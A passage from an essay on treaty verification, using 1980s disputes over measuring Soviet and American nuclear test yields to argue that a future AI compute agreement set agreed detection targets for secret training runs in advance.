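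In 1987 a Defense Department official told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be as large as 300, "with 95 percent probability". The chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less was actually about 1 in 40. It was equally likely to measure 600 or more, so a country could not rely on measurement error to hide a violation. The following year, the director of the American arms control agency treated the weakness of the measurements as evidence of cheating. He explained that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating," he said.

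The uncertainty was also easier to reduce than officials implied. With Z independent methods, each uncertain by a factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z)

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. This would have required seismic stations inside the Soviet Union. In 1987 the White House declined to fund them while complaining that seismologists lacked data from inside the country.

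In 1988 the American government measured one of its own Nevada tests at 155 to 163 kilotons, using its preferred method, a cable near the bomb. Officials said the test had complied with the limit, and it probably had, since the reading exceeded the limit by less than the method's margin of error. They had not made the same allowance for Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the institutions judging whether a test ban could be verified also wanted to keep testing.

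Opponents of a compute agreement could use every possible evasion that researchers publish against it, and Daley expects some to present impossible demands as engineering requirements. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon warn AI researchers against planning around the worst case, and say that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. But supporters of an agreement have a bias too, and may explain away real violations to keep it alive, as NIPP complains.

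Negotiators can make both abuses harder by agreeing on how much doubt is acceptable before a dispute arises. Panda describes the IAEA's central task as detecting in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, a standard that includes both an amount and a deadline. A compute agreement might require a 90% chance of detecting a secret run of 2.88 million chip-hours within thirty days. Anyone who then called the system inadequate would have to show that it missed the target, or argue openly for a different one.

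The target would need to be based on credible tests. Daley suggests that both sides agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose who is paying, let others repeat the work and report the range of uncertainty. Experts trusted by both sides could test the more sensitive attacks in private and publish only their conclusions. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on similar work before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty adopted many of its ideas. AI negotiators could not take that long, because a computing target goes out of date. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a dangerous model, inspectors would have to be able to catch a run of 1.44 million chip-hours instead.
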